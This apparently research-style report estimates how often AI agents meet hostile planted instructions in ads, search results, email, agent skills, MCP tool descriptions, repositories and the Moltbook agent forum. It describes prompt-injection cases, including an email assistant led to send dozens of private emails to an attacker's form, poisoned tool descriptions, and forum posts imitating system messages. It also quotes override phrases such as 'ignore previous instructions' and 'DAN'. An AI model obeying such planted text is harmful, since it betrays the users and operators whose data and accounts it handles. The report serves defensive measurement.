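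Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts 8.3 billion ads blocked or removed in the year and 24.9 million advertiser accounts suspended. Google stopped more than 99% of those ads before anyone saw them. That percentage covers only the ads Google caught, so it doesn't show how many bad ads Google missed. The published numbers are consistent with about 84 million missed ads if Google caught 99% of all bad ads, or about 2.1 billion if it caught 80%. Calculating an abuse rate for the ads that agents see would also require the total number of ads shown.

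Counts of removed ads and suspended accounts depend on enforcement as well as abuse. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Removed 8.3 Billion Ads* (2026) gives the previous year's total as 5.1 billion, so removals rose by about 63%. Account suspensions fell from 39.2 million to 24.9 million over the same period, according to PPC Land, which Google attributes to more precise enforcement. Either count alone could therefore mislead a reader about whether abuse was rising or falling.

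Most of the removed ads also had little to do with attacks on readers. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* links 602 million of them, about 7%, to scams. The largest category was misuse of the advertising network, with 1.29 billion ads, according to heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025*. None of these categories counts text written to hijack an AI agent, and reviewers looking for fraud against people may not look for it.

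*What It Is, Not What It Says* measured how much of a page comes from third parties, including ads, on the landing pages of 1,270 popular sites in September 2026. On average, third parties had created or changed 22.7% of a page's elements, such as links, images and paragraphs. The share was 34.3% on news sites and 12.9% on sites about society. A browser's own record of where elements come from gave only 10%, because it counts whatever another company's script writes into the main page as the site's own.

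These percentages do not measure how much text a stranger could plant. Site owners chose many of the companies counted as third parties, which supply things like cookie notices and video players. A stranger has to go through one of these companies, for instance by buying an ad. The count also includes elements whose behaviour a script changed without changing the text, and some of the supposed third parties were the site's own image servers under another name. An agent that downloads a page's source without running the scripts will miss most of what the scripts add.

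### Search results

Search-result poisoning means getting chosen text into the results that people or agents receive. An attacker can push his own page up the rankings or add text to a page that already ranks well. A new page has to get past the search engine's ranking and spam controls, which is hard enough that annual spending on search optimisation, most of it by ordinary businesses, exceeds 80 billion dollars by Zhang and colleagues' estimate. Adding text to a popular thread avoids most of that difficulty, which is why the recurring pages in their study matter.

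Audits of AI search measure the share of cited sources on which a stranger could easily publish. This is weaker evidence than an abuse rate for this route, which would be the share of results returned to agents that someone had manipulated. In May 2026, Mochizuki and Noguchi asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search on, about political parties in the United States and Japan, and collected 3,861 answers. They classed each cited source by how hard it is to place text there. Social platforms and self-run sites with no editor count as low-barrier, news media and companies as medium, and universities and governments as high. The parties' own sites form separate classes.

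Low-barrier sources made up 12.9% of Gemini's citations in the United States and 17.2% in Japan, but at most 0.1% of GPT-5's in either country. The classes mix two of the senses of "attacker-writable", because a forum that anyone can join and a site that an attacker registered both count as low-barrier. Mochizuki and Noguchi measured where malicious content could appear and did not look for the content itself.

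GPT-5's low figure agrees with the three user-generated citations that Zhang and colleagues found for OpenAI Deep Research, but it may not hold outside politics. Political parties have official sites, and GPT-5 drew 67.2% of its American citations and 83.1% of its Japanese ones from the site of the party in question. There is no official site for a question such as where to find the best brunch in Detroit. The American share also varied by party. It was 86.8% for opposition parties and only 10.3% for the governing Republican Party.

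Other audits found shares similar to Gemini's. An earlier paper by the same group, *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025), put low-barrier sources at about 30% of citations on political questions. The group tested a newer Gemini model the second time, so the drop since then does not show that AI search has become safer. In Chinese-language AI search, *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that social media and independent creators received 16.4% of citations (26,089), spread over 68 domains.

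A spam rate measured on the first page of ordinary search results applies only partly to AI search services, because they also read sources that don't appear there. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of 55,393 queries in which nearly 30% of the domains cited by Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, were absent from the first page shown with them.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran a detector on the cited sources that could be downloaded and classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. This share is not an abuse rate, because many honest publishers use AI to write and such detectors make mistakes.

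### The limit a writable share sets

At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, an agent that works like Co-STORM and answers 1,000 research questions a year would retrieve about 12,500 pages, of which about 2,100 would be on the eight platforms. Posts on those platforms could therefore expose it to hostile text on at most about 2,100 pages a year. If one in a thousand of those pages carried hostile text, the agent would encounter about two a year. The writable share gives only the upper limit, and estimating the fraction of those pages that carry hostile text requires looking for planted text.

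The limit also leaves out the other 10,400 pages. Their owners can write anything they like on them, advertisers may have bought space on some, and attackers may have broken into a few. This gap is large in practice, since site operators had placed most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, and blocking forums would not have kept those out. An agent's operator should therefore estimate visitors' posts, material embedded from other companies, and the owner's own text on unfamiliar sites separately, each with its own page count and prevalence.

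## What spam and phishing rates say about an agent's inbox

Anyone with the address can write to an agent's inbox, but web crawls don't measure π for email, where π is the share of items that carry a hostile instruction. Mail providers have for many years counted phishing emails, which trick people into revealing a password, opening a malicious file or paying a fraudster. The phishing rate is a reasonable place to begin because phishing and indirect prompt injection both start with a message in the victim's inbox.

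### From the sender to the click

An email provider's gateway, the filter that checks incoming mail, rejects some phishing emails and puts others in the spam folder. The rest reach the inbox, where some people open them and a few click a link or reply. No one appears to publish counts that follow the same messages through all these stages, so an estimate has to combine counts made in different ways.

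The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, bases its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) on phishing reports from its members and the public. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) counts the phishing that Microsoft's systems detect. Proofpoint, which sells an email filter, compared its product with Microsoft's at 696 customers between July 2025 and April 2026. Verizon's yearly report on data breaches covers simulations in which firms send fake phishing emails to their own staff. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* quotes the latest result.

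| Stage | Latest figure | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 83,951 email campaigns, April–June 2026 | None; a campaign is a distinct subject line that someone reported | APWG |
| Caught by filters | 7.6 billion phishing emails, April–June 2026 | None; the total volume of mail is missing | Microsoft |
| Put in the spam folder | No separate figure | | |
| Delivered | 408 "advanced threats" per 1,000 users per year | Users | Proofpoint |
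| Opened | No figure | | |
| Acted on | Median click rate of 1.4% | Simulated phishing emails | Help Net Security |

Even trends in these counts are hard to interpret without a denominator. Microsoft's count for April to June was about 8% below the 8.3 billion it detected in the previous quarter. Over the same period, APWG's count of phishing websites rose 10%, to about 1.07 million, and its count of email campaigns more than doubled from 35,583. APWG adds that mail systems sometimes stop people from forwarding phishing emails to it, so its numbers also depend on reporters' mail filters.

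An agent's exposure depends mainly on what is delivered to the inbox. Proofpoint's figure of 408 has the right denominator, but it could be too high. Proofpoint competes with Microsoft and used its own product to identify threats, and firms that try a new filter may be those whose old filter missed the most. The figure could also be too low, because the comparison cannot count threats that both products missed, and "advanced threats" may leave out ordinary phishing.

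In a benchmark from June, Microsoft (2026) also measured threats missed per 1,000 users, and found that its Defender product missed 59% fewer serious threats than the closest rival gateway. In the first edition of the series, Microsoft did not count a threat as missed if the rival removed it shortly after delivery, but the June edition counts every threat that a rival failed to detect before delivery. The newer definition suits an agent that reads mail on arrival, because the agent may have already read a message by the time it is removed.

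According to the June benchmark, Defender "removes an average of 96.03%" of malicious messages that reached the inbox. That figure is almost certainly Defender's share of the messages that some product removed. In an earlier edition, Microsoft credited 45% of such removals to Defender and 55% to add-on products from other companies, and those shares add up to 100%. We therefore can't use the 96% to estimate how many malicious messages every product missed.

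The click rate covers emails that firms or their suppliers wrote, and real attackers may write better or worse ones. Verizon reports that simulations by phone, including calls and texts, had a median click rate 40% higher than those by email. Incident counts measure phishing's share of successful break-ins rather than its chance of success per email, so they can make phishing look far more successful. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers got in by phishing in just over half of the incidents that Cisco Talos, a security firm, investigated between March and June, up from a third in the previous quarter. That share could rise because other kinds of attack became less common.

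### Who gets the most phishing

The number of phishing and malware emails differs widely between users, which a per-user average doesn't show. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) studied 1.2 billion emails that Gmail's classifiers had flagged between 7 April and 31 August 2020. About 532 million contained a link that Google had identified as phishing, and 680 million had a malicious attachment. An average of 17.0 million users received at least one such email each week.

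The median user targeted with phishing got one such email that week, while 10% got at least five. In the busiest week, 117 million phishing emails went to 41 million people, a mean of 2.9 each. As with tool calls, a yearly total should start from the mean rather than the median.

To find out who was at risk, the study compared targeted users with a 10% sample of everyone else. It used a separate statistical model for each week to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed.

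| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds of being targeted in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Email address exposed in a data breach | Not exposed | 5.2 times |
| Very active Gmail user | Inactive user | 5.2 times |
| Aged 55–64 | Aged 18–24 | 1.6 times |
| Uses Gmail only on a phone | Uses several kinds of device | 0.8 times |

The breach figure is only a rough guide because it varied widely from week to week, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The odds also compare leaked addresses with other addresses, so multiplying an average rate by 5.2 would overstate the rate for a leaked address. If half of all addresses had leaked and the risk in any week was small, a leaked address would get about 1.7 times the average.

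The study counted flagged emails, most of which presumably never reached an inbox, and it overlapped with the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The count also depends heavily on the definition of an attack. The study's total works out to about 8 million emails a day, whereas *New research reveals who's targeted by email attacks* (Kumaran and Thomas, 2021) reports that Google stops more than 100 million harmful emails a day.

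Attack emails are spread unevenly over time as well as across targets. The largest 10% of phishing campaigns sent 76% of the phishing emails, 89% of malware campaigns lasted a single day, and the weekly volume sometimes rose by 500%. Sampling a mailbox for one week could therefore catch a burst or miss one, so sampling several weeks spread over a year would give a better estimate.

### Targeted mail inside firms

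An agent may treat a colleague's email as safe, but an attacker who has taken over the colleague's account could have written it. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, measured how often this happens. They examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. They identified attacks from reports by users and administrators, and from a detector whose alerts they checked by hand.

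One study found 1,902 distinct phishing emails sent from 154 hijacked accounts, or about 17 in every million emails sent. The rate in ordinary firms is probably lower, because the researchers chose 23 of the organisations for having reported such attacks. But a rate per email sent also understates how many phishing emails arrive, because one email can have many recipients. The 1,902 emails went to 101,276 recipients, about 53 each, and 41,740 of the recipients were colleagues of the hijacked user.

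The other 69 organisations were a random sample of the security company's customers, and 10 of them (14%) had at least one attack in the seven months. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 25%. Among all 33 organisations that had an attack, 20 had at least two hijacked accounts. An earlier study of a single company by some of the same researchers found two such attacks in three and a half years. Most organisations therefore have no attacks in a given half-year, and those that are attacked tend to have more than one hijacked account.

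Few attackers tailored their messages, even though they had access to a real employee's mailbox. Only 13 of 180 incidents (7%) had content specific to the recipient or the organisation, and only three addressed the recipient by name. More than 94% of the hijacked accounts sent messages to over 100 people, and the median attacker who succeeded gained one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted. But the detector searched for emails with many recipients, so it would tend to miss an attacker who wrote a single careful message to one person. The share of tailored attacks may therefore be higher than 7%, and these are the attacks a firm with valuable secrets has most reason to fear.

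The office assistant whose log listed 13 outside messages a day could also receive hostile text in mail from colleagues, which the log leaves out. A firm could assume that this mail carries no hostile text for most of the year, then add the chance of an incident in which a large share of its staff receive the same hostile message within hours.

Automation is also making the distinction between targeted and untargeted mail less clear. On 1 June 2026, Microsoft observed one sender reach more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. A script filled in the name of each firm's executive and wrote to shared addresses such as "hr", "payroll" and "accountsreceivable". Shared mailboxes like these are obvious candidates for an agent to manage. Their addresses are easy to guess, so an operator should expect them to receive a higher rate of malicious mail than a typical employee's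 inbox.

### A worked estimate for one inbox

Proofpoint's 408 missed threats per 1,000 users come to 0.41 per inbox per year, or about one every two and a half years. The office assistant reads about 3,250 outside messages in 250 working days, so roughly one in 8,000 of them would be a phishing email that the filter missed.

Getting from there to hostile instructions takes two more numbers, and neither has a published measurement.

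- q is the number of emails with hostile instructions that attackers send for each phishing email they send.
- f is how much more likely such an email is to get past the filter than a phishing email is.

The expected number delivered per inbox per year is 0.41 × q × f. In Proofpoint's comparison, Microsoft's filter missed a median of 27.1% of the threats that Proofpoint blocked. If 27.1% is the filter's miss rate for phishing, f cannot exceed 3.7, because a filter that stops nothing misses 100%, which is about 3.7 times 27.1%.

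| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails delivered per inbox per year | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| q | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| f | 1 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Emails with hostile instructions, per inbox per year | 0.00004 | 0.0008 | 0.015 |
| The same, for a firm with 1,000 inboxes | 0.04 | 0.8 | 15 |

A firm with 1,000 inboxes would receive one such email about every 25 years in the low case and 15 a year in the high case. Even in the high case, a single inbox would receive one about every 66 years. The high estimate is about 370 times the low one, and q accounts for a factor of 100 in that difference. The values of q are guesses meant to cover what seems plausible while such emails are still rare. If every phishing email carried a line for AI assistants, q would be 1 and an inbox would receive up to 1.5 such emails a year.

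The operator can improve the starting figure with data on its own email. Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender* (2025) describes a page where Microsoft's customers can see the malicious messages its filter let through and compare their own detection rates with the average across Microsoft. The page relies partly on user reports, so it will miss hostile emails that no one noticed. Injected instructions are more likely to be missed because the attacker may have hidden them from human readers.

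The example covers untargeted mail only, so any risk of a targeted attack like EchoLeak comes on top.

### Where agents differ from people

An agent that sorts a mailbox reads all of the mail, including messages a person would leave unopened, so its exposure is higher than a count of opened phishing emails would suggest. The estimate above already accounts for this because it starts from delivered mail. An assistant that searches the mailbox only when its user asks a question reads less, so 0.41 is too high a starting point for it.

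An agent encounters more malicious email if it reads messages sooner, because filters detect some threats only after delivery. In Proofpoint's comparison, Microsoft took a median of 41.7 minutes to detect threats that Proofpoint had already blocked. A person who checks mail at lunchtime may never see those messages, but an agent that handles each email as it arrives will have read them. Making the agent wait an hour would let the filter find more than half of the threats it detects late, and the delay would matter little for mail that isn't urgent.

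An agent that searches the spam folder also reads messages that the filter caught. It could read up to 3.7 times as many phishing emails as an agent that reads only the inbox, if the filter sends everything it catches to the spam folder and rejects nothing. The high case already allows for this because it assumes the filter stops nothing. An operator can prevent the increase by denying the agent access to the folder.

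Filters learned from attacks on people, which probably raises f. In Microsoft's data, 94–96% of the malicious links and attachments were attempts to steal passwords, but an email can attack an assistant with plain text alone. Phishing without links already exists, and the 1 June campaign had no malicious link or attachment and passed the usual checks on the sender's domain. Since July, however, Defender has also checked email for prompt injection. According to a Microsoft notice (2026), it does so by default for customers on higher plans and quarantines the clearest cases before an AI system can process them. This should lower f for those customers, but Microsoft does not appear to have published a catch rate.

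A malicious calendar invitation can add an entry to a user's calendar without the user opening anything, so an agent that never reads email could still read the attacker's text while looking for a free slot. Such invitations made up only about 4% of malicious attachments in Microsoft's data, but their number nearly quadrupled in June.

A phishing email usually needs a person to click or reply, but an injected instruction can work as soon as the agent reads it. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes such a flaw in an email assistant. When a user asked only for a summary of recent mail, an instruction in one message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, including medical and legal ones, to an attacker's online form. Not needing a click raises s, the share of instructions that the agent obeys, but doesn't change the encounter rate. Multiplying the number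 of hostile emails by the 1.4% click rate for people would therefore be a mistake.

The strongest reason to expect fewer attacks than these rates suggest is that attackers may not yet find agents worth targeting. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* describes injection against agents that manage mailboxes as mostly proof of concept, and predicts that it will stay rare until such agents are common. The company sells email protection and would gain from alarming its customers, so this statement is more believable. The attackers Ho and colleagues studied also put little effort into each message.

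A sender whose script already writes thousands of emails can add a sentence aimed at AI assistants with almost no effort, and a few large senders can change the rate quickly. In the Gmail study, malware emails numbered under 500,000 a week until Emotet, a network of hijacked computers, resumed sending in July 2020. The weekly count then peaked at 224 million. A low value of q measured this year could therefore be out of date within weeks.

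### Direct evidence

As of October 2026, no mail provider or researcher appears to have published the share of real emails that carry instructions for an AI agent. Google is well placed to measure it, but Gavish describes a different approach for Gmail and Google's other office products. Google finds new attacks through internal testers, rewards for outside researchers and public reports, then tests its defences on simulated attacks. These methods identify possible attacks and measure how well the defences work, but they don't count the attacks that arrive in inboxes. Abnormal AI's *The Instructions Hidden in the Email Your Copilot Read* (2026) opens with an email telling an assistant to forward the latest invoice, but presents it as an illustration.

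A firm with 1,000 inboxes could narrow the range by scanning its own mail. If each inbox receives 3,250 outside messages a year, the firm has 3.25 million to check, and in the high case about 15 of them would contain hostile instructions. Finding none would nearly rule that case out, provided the scanner can recognise such instructions. It would not distinguish between the other two cases, because in the middle case the firm would have a 45% chance of finding none.

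## Code repositories, agent add-ons and agent forums

Many agents, especially those that write code, read text that comes from neither the open web nor email. A coding agent reads a project's files, issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes), as well as the documentation of packages (bundles of other people's code).

Agents also use add-ons. Some are servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Each server supplies a list of tools with written descriptions, which the agent's software passes to the model. Others are skills, which are folders that contain an instruction file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. There are also forums where agents post for other agents to read.

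| Channel | Who can write to it | Usual checks |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | Maintainers' review |
| Issues and pull requests on a public project | Almost anyone with an account on the hosting site | Spam controls; maintainers can restrict posting |
| Packages | Anyone with an account on the package registry | Automated malware scans, often after publication |
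| MCP tool descriptions | The server's publisher, who can change them later | Depends on the registry and on whether the user reads them |
| MCP tool output | Whoever wrote the data that the tool returns | Usually none |
| Skills | Anyone with a GitHub account, in most cases | Depends on the marketplace |
| Agent forums | Anyone who registers an account | Depends on the forum |

Skill marketplaces differ in how they accept and check skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. ClawHub, which serves users of the open-source assistant OpenClaw, requires a GitHub account, stores each skill itself and scans it with VirusTotal and a language model. SkillsDirectory also requires a GitHub account, moderates submissions and applies more than 50 rules. Skills.sh requires no login, because it lists a skill once someone installs it with the site's command-line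 tool, and it displays the verdicts of outside scanners. Two other sites, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, list skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them.

### Skills: vulnerable, suspicious or hostile

Headlines about skills often lump together vulnerable, suspicious and hostile ones. A vulnerable skill has a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as careless handling of passwords. A suspicious skill matches a pattern that a scanner looks for. A hostile skill is designed to harm the person who installs it, and only hostile skills count toward π, the share of items that carry a hostile instruction.

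The widely quoted figure of 26.1% is the share of skills that *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found to be vulnerable, among 31,132 collected in December 2025. The security company Snyk headlined its own scan "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads", which appears to count lesser flaws as attacks. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, Snyk found critical flaws in 13.4% of 3,984 skills and lesser ones, such as hard-coded API keys, in 36.82%, which is 1,467 skills.

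*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) both report hostile agent skills that were confirmed by hand.

| | Holzbauer and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Etteib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub | 98,380 skills from two registries, January 2026 | About 134,000 skills from three marketplaces |
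| Detector | Marketplace scanners, Cisco's scanner and a language model | Pattern matching and a language model, then test runs | A small model picks out passages and a larger one judges them |
| Suspicious | 3.8–41.9%, depending on the scanner | 4,287 (4.4%) | 359 sent for review |
| Checked by hand | 18 repositories, all judged benign | 762 skills | 359 skills |
| Confirmed hostile | None | 157 (0.16%) | 131 (0.10%) |

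Scanner verdicts are a poor guide to whether a skill is malicious because scanners rarely agree on which skills to flag. Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 (31%), but all five flagged only 33 (0.12%).

Holzbauer and colleagues then examined 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, alongside the GitHub project that each skill came from, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The 0.52% is a share of these flagged cases, although a reader of the abstract could take it as a share of all skills. The check can clear real attacks, because an attacker can write a plausible project around a hostile skill.

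The 0.16% from Liu and colleagues is the best-supported rate. They ran every suspicious skill in an isolated environment, with fake passwords as bait, and recorded its network traffic and file access. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 skills that triggered an alert, and counted a skill as malicious only when both rated it at least probably malicious. The registries removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them.

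The rate is a lower bound. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were missed attacks. Applying that share to all 4,130 would add about 78 skills and bring the rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the reviewed skills contained triggers that did not fire within the test's 60-second limit. If all such skills among the 4,130 were hostile, the rate would be about 4%, so most of the uncertainty comes from skills whose behaviour nobody saw. Etteib and colleagues probably undercounted too, because they set a strict threshold to limit false alarms. Their paper gives a precision of 83%, but 131 out of 359 is 36%, so the 83% must come from some other count.

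Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the harmful elements in SKILL.md files, which the model reads. Only 24 of the 157 hostile skills told the agent to override its rules. Another 110 fetched and ran outside code without telling it to do so. A search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would therefore miss most hostile skills.

A few publishers can account for much of a rate. One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, published 54.1% of the confirmed skills, and without that attacker the rate would fall to about 0.07%. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a scan of 6,309 listings from July and August 2026, found an average of 4.1 listings per publisher on skillsmp.com and 1.7 on ClawHub. An operator who takes many skills from a few publishers should therefore count publishers as well as skills.

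The percentage of malicious skills in a fast-growing marketplace is of little use without a date. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a report by Cisco that attackers planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the marketplace, which implies a total of about 4,000. ClawHub offered 18,412 skills on 9 March 2026, and the same 800 would have been about 4% of those.

### Tool servers

Most scans of MCP servers count vulnerable ones. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers on the public internet in July 2026. It audited 414 of 640 confirmed servers and found 68 vulnerabilities, so at most 16% of the audited servers had one. As with attacker-writable pages, the count does not show whether anyone has planted text.

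These rates also depend on which servers are sampled. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites one study that found flaws in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, and another that found 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries, or 1.2%. It also cites a finding that more than half the projects on six marketplaces were invalid or of low value. Agents are unlikely to connect to those, so a rate that includes them understates the rate among servers people use.

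Tool poisoning, or hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description, is more relevant to estimating exposure. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) found signs of it in 5.5% of the same 1,899 servers. But *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified only six suspicious descriptions on mcp.so, a large registry. Four were demonstrations, and the other two could confuse a model about which tool to use. One of the six told the model to call a tool named "mark_email_as_handled" after finishing its task, which might be an ordinary instruction in an email program.

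The rate of confirmed hostile descriptions could therefore be close to zero, and 5.5% is better read as the rate of suspicious servers. An operator whose agent uses a dozen servers can avoid choosing between these figures by reading all the descriptions. Rereading them whenever they change can catch hostile text that a publisher adds after users trust the server. Servers also come and go quickly. In Padilla's study, 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

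Reading the tool descriptions will not reveal attacker-controlled text in tool output. A harmless server that fetches support tickets will pass on whatever customers wrote in them, so the operator should use the text's original source to estimate how often it is attacker-controlled, as for web pages and email.

### Repositories and packages

The skill scans also measure one kind of repository file, because most skills come from public GitHub repositories. They are little help in estimating rates for other files, issues or pull requests. Anyone can open an issue on most public projects without approval, but changing a file requires a maintainer's consent, so the two should have separate rates. A firm can scan a year of issues and pull requests on the projects its agents work on, and read every match. It should count text from outside contributors separately from text by its own staff.

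For packages, malware counts are a poor substitute for counts of encounters with hostile instructions. Liu and colleagues cite research in which 74.8% of malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code, reached end users, but this figure doesn't measure the share of all packages that are malicious. Malware in a package can also run without the model reading any of it. A package counts as an encounter with a hostile instruction only if it puts text in front of the model, for instance in its documentation or in a message it prints during installation.

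### Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. People can also post there through agent accounts. Since early February, posters have had to pass a CAPTCHA, but both people and language models can pass it.

In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) searched Moltbook for prompt injection as part of a master's degree. A keyword scanner flagged 13,799 of 137,014 posts and comments (10.07%), compared with 18.85% in an earlier, smaller collection. Keane attributes the drop to one account, moltshellbroker, which wrote 27% of the flagged items in the earlier collection but 3.1% in the larger one.

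The earlier rate of 18.85% doesn't fit the paper's own counts. The scanner flagged 4,209 of the 47,735 items in that collection, which is 8.8%. A rate of 18.85% would require a total of about 22,300 items. That number doesn't appear in the paper and matches neither the 15,200 posts nor the 32,535 comments in the collection, so the denominator is unknown. With the stated total, the rate rose slightly from one collection to the next instead of dropping.

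The figures for the account are also inconsistent. It wrote 1,137 of the flagged items in the first collection. The second collection expanded the first, so it should contain at least that many, yet 3.1% of 13,799 is only about 430. The 1,137 items were more than a quarter of everything flagged in the first collection, so one account can substantially affect a rate in a small collection.

Keane calibrated the scanner against a manual review of 500 items, but the paper gives no error rate from that review, and the calibration missed a serious bug. *The Substring Trap*, his correction of the scanner's results, explains that the scanner matched keywords even inside longer words. "DAN", the name of a well-known trick for making chatbots ignore their rules, matched "redundant", "dance" and "dangerous". The scanner had flagged 9.87% of 207,391 items. Matching only whole words, with the same 56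 keywords, reduced that to 1.48%.

The same bug probably inflated the 10.07% figure too, although the correction does not mention that figure. The method was similar, and 65.2% of the injections in the paper's smaller collection were attempts to replace the model's identity, the category that includes DAN.

*The Substring Trap* treats 1.48% as an upper bound, because a post that discusses an attack can match the same keywords as a real attack. Its lower bound is 0.083%, the share that matched high-confidence phrases. Both bounds are uncertain, because the scanner misses attacks worded in other ways and nobody has yet labelled a sample by hand to see how many matches are real.

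A second study, *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from the forum's first seventeen days and classed 18.28% as harmful. According to the full text, reprinted in the essay *No Agent's Land*, most of these were toxic or manipulative posts, such as insults and emotional pressure. Only 3,378 posts, or 1.48%, were in the malicious class, which a security expert reviewed by hand. This percentage matches Keane's corrected figure by coincidence, since his counts keyword matches in posts and comments, while the malicious class includes cryptocurrency scams and other frauds that may contain no instruction to an agent.

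The malicious class also seems to leave out some injections. On 31 January, two accounts, probably run by one person, published 1,884 posts (0.8% of the collection) that imitated hidden system messages and told agents to upvote and follow. Most of these must be in another class, since the largest group of similar posts in the malicious class had only 207 members. An unwanted upvote does little harm, but the posts meet the definition of a hostile instruction if they waste the operator's money or misuse its account.

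*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt injection made up 3.7% of the attacks detected on Moltbook. This figure can't be used as π, which is a share of everything posted.

Even the low estimates imply many encounters. According to the security company Zenity, an OpenClaw agent connected to Moltbook fetches new content every 30 minutes by default, without human review. If each fetch brought in ten new posts, the agent would read 480 a day. If 0.083% of posts contained hostile instructions, it would encounter one about every two and a half days, and at 1.48% it would encounter about seven a day. The middle estimate for an office inbox was less than one encounter per thousand years.

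### Why these rates can exceed the web's

The confirmed rate for skills is about 1,600 per million, roughly 200 times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, which was eight planted instructions per million web addresses. The web figure includes instructions that aren't hostile, so the true gap is probably wider.

Hostile items make up a larger share of skill marketplaces than of the web partly because the marketplaces are much smaller. Eight hundred hostile skills made up a fifth of one new marketplace, but 800 hostile pages would be a negligible share of a billion web pages. Attackers also have more to gain per item, because almost everyone who installs a skill has an agent that can run commands, while people read most web pages without an agent. Publishing a skill is also easy, and sites that only index GitHub require no approval.

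Hostile text is also harder to detect in a skill. Etteib and colleagues point out that a skill consists of instructions from a stranger that the agent is supposed to follow, so a few hostile lines look much like the rest. This similarity probably also raises s, the rate at which agents obey.

### One add-on, many agents

A rate per listing gives every add-on equal weight, but agents' exposure depends on which add-ons people install. If one skill in 10,000 is malicious and accounts for a tenth of all installations, the rate is 0.01% per listing and 10% per installation. Popular skills can be malicious. Fortune (2026) reports that attackers uploaded 14 skills disguised as cryptocurrency tools to ClawHub within days, and that one reached the site's front page.

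An attacker can also take over an add-on that people already use. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory's command-line tool download skills from GitHub repositories. If a repository's owner has changed account names, someone else may be able to register the old name and put a different skill at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories vulnerable to this. They supplied 121 skills, the most popular of which had 2,032 downloads. The researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars (users' bookmarks), so there may be more.

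Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents with ten skills each, and 0.16% of skills are hostile. If each agent has its own random selection, about 16 agents will have a hostile skill. If the firm gives every agent the same ten, there is a 98.4% chance that none has one and a 1.6% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of affected agents is about 16 either way, but the shared set concentrates the risk in one large incident.

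An installed add-on can also produce repeated encounters. A tool's description typically enters the model's input in every session that connects to its server, so one poisoned description could cause 1,000 encounters a year for an agent that runs 1,000 of these sessions. A skill's short description is also always in the input, but the agent loads the full instructions only when they appear relevant. The operator should record how many add-ons each agent has and how often it loads them.

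Forum posts can reach many agents too. Zenity Labs published posts on Moltbook that led agents to a harmless page it controlled, after adapting them to the forum's rate limits and duplicate checks. The Decoder reports that more than 1,000 agent endpoints in over 70 countries visited the page within a week. The count includes only agents that followed the link, so more probably read the posts. Posts that told a story worked, while crude injections did not, which suggests that a keyword scanner would have missed the successful ones.

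## Searching web crawls for planted instructions

Measuring π for web pages requires searching a large collection of pages for text meant for AI systems. Common Crawl, the public archive that Wettig and colleagues sorted by format, suits this because it publishes a new snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. Three published searches of it counted very different things. One found planted instructions on about 9,700 pages, another found injection attempts on 30 sites, and Google gave no total for the third.

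### From 1.2 billion addresses to 9,676 pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. They assigned its files in rotation to 50 programs, each of which stopped after 25 million URLs. Together the programs covered about half of the snapshot, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. They appear to have read roughly the first half of the file list, so the results hold for the whole snapshot only if Common Crawl doesn't sort its files by content.

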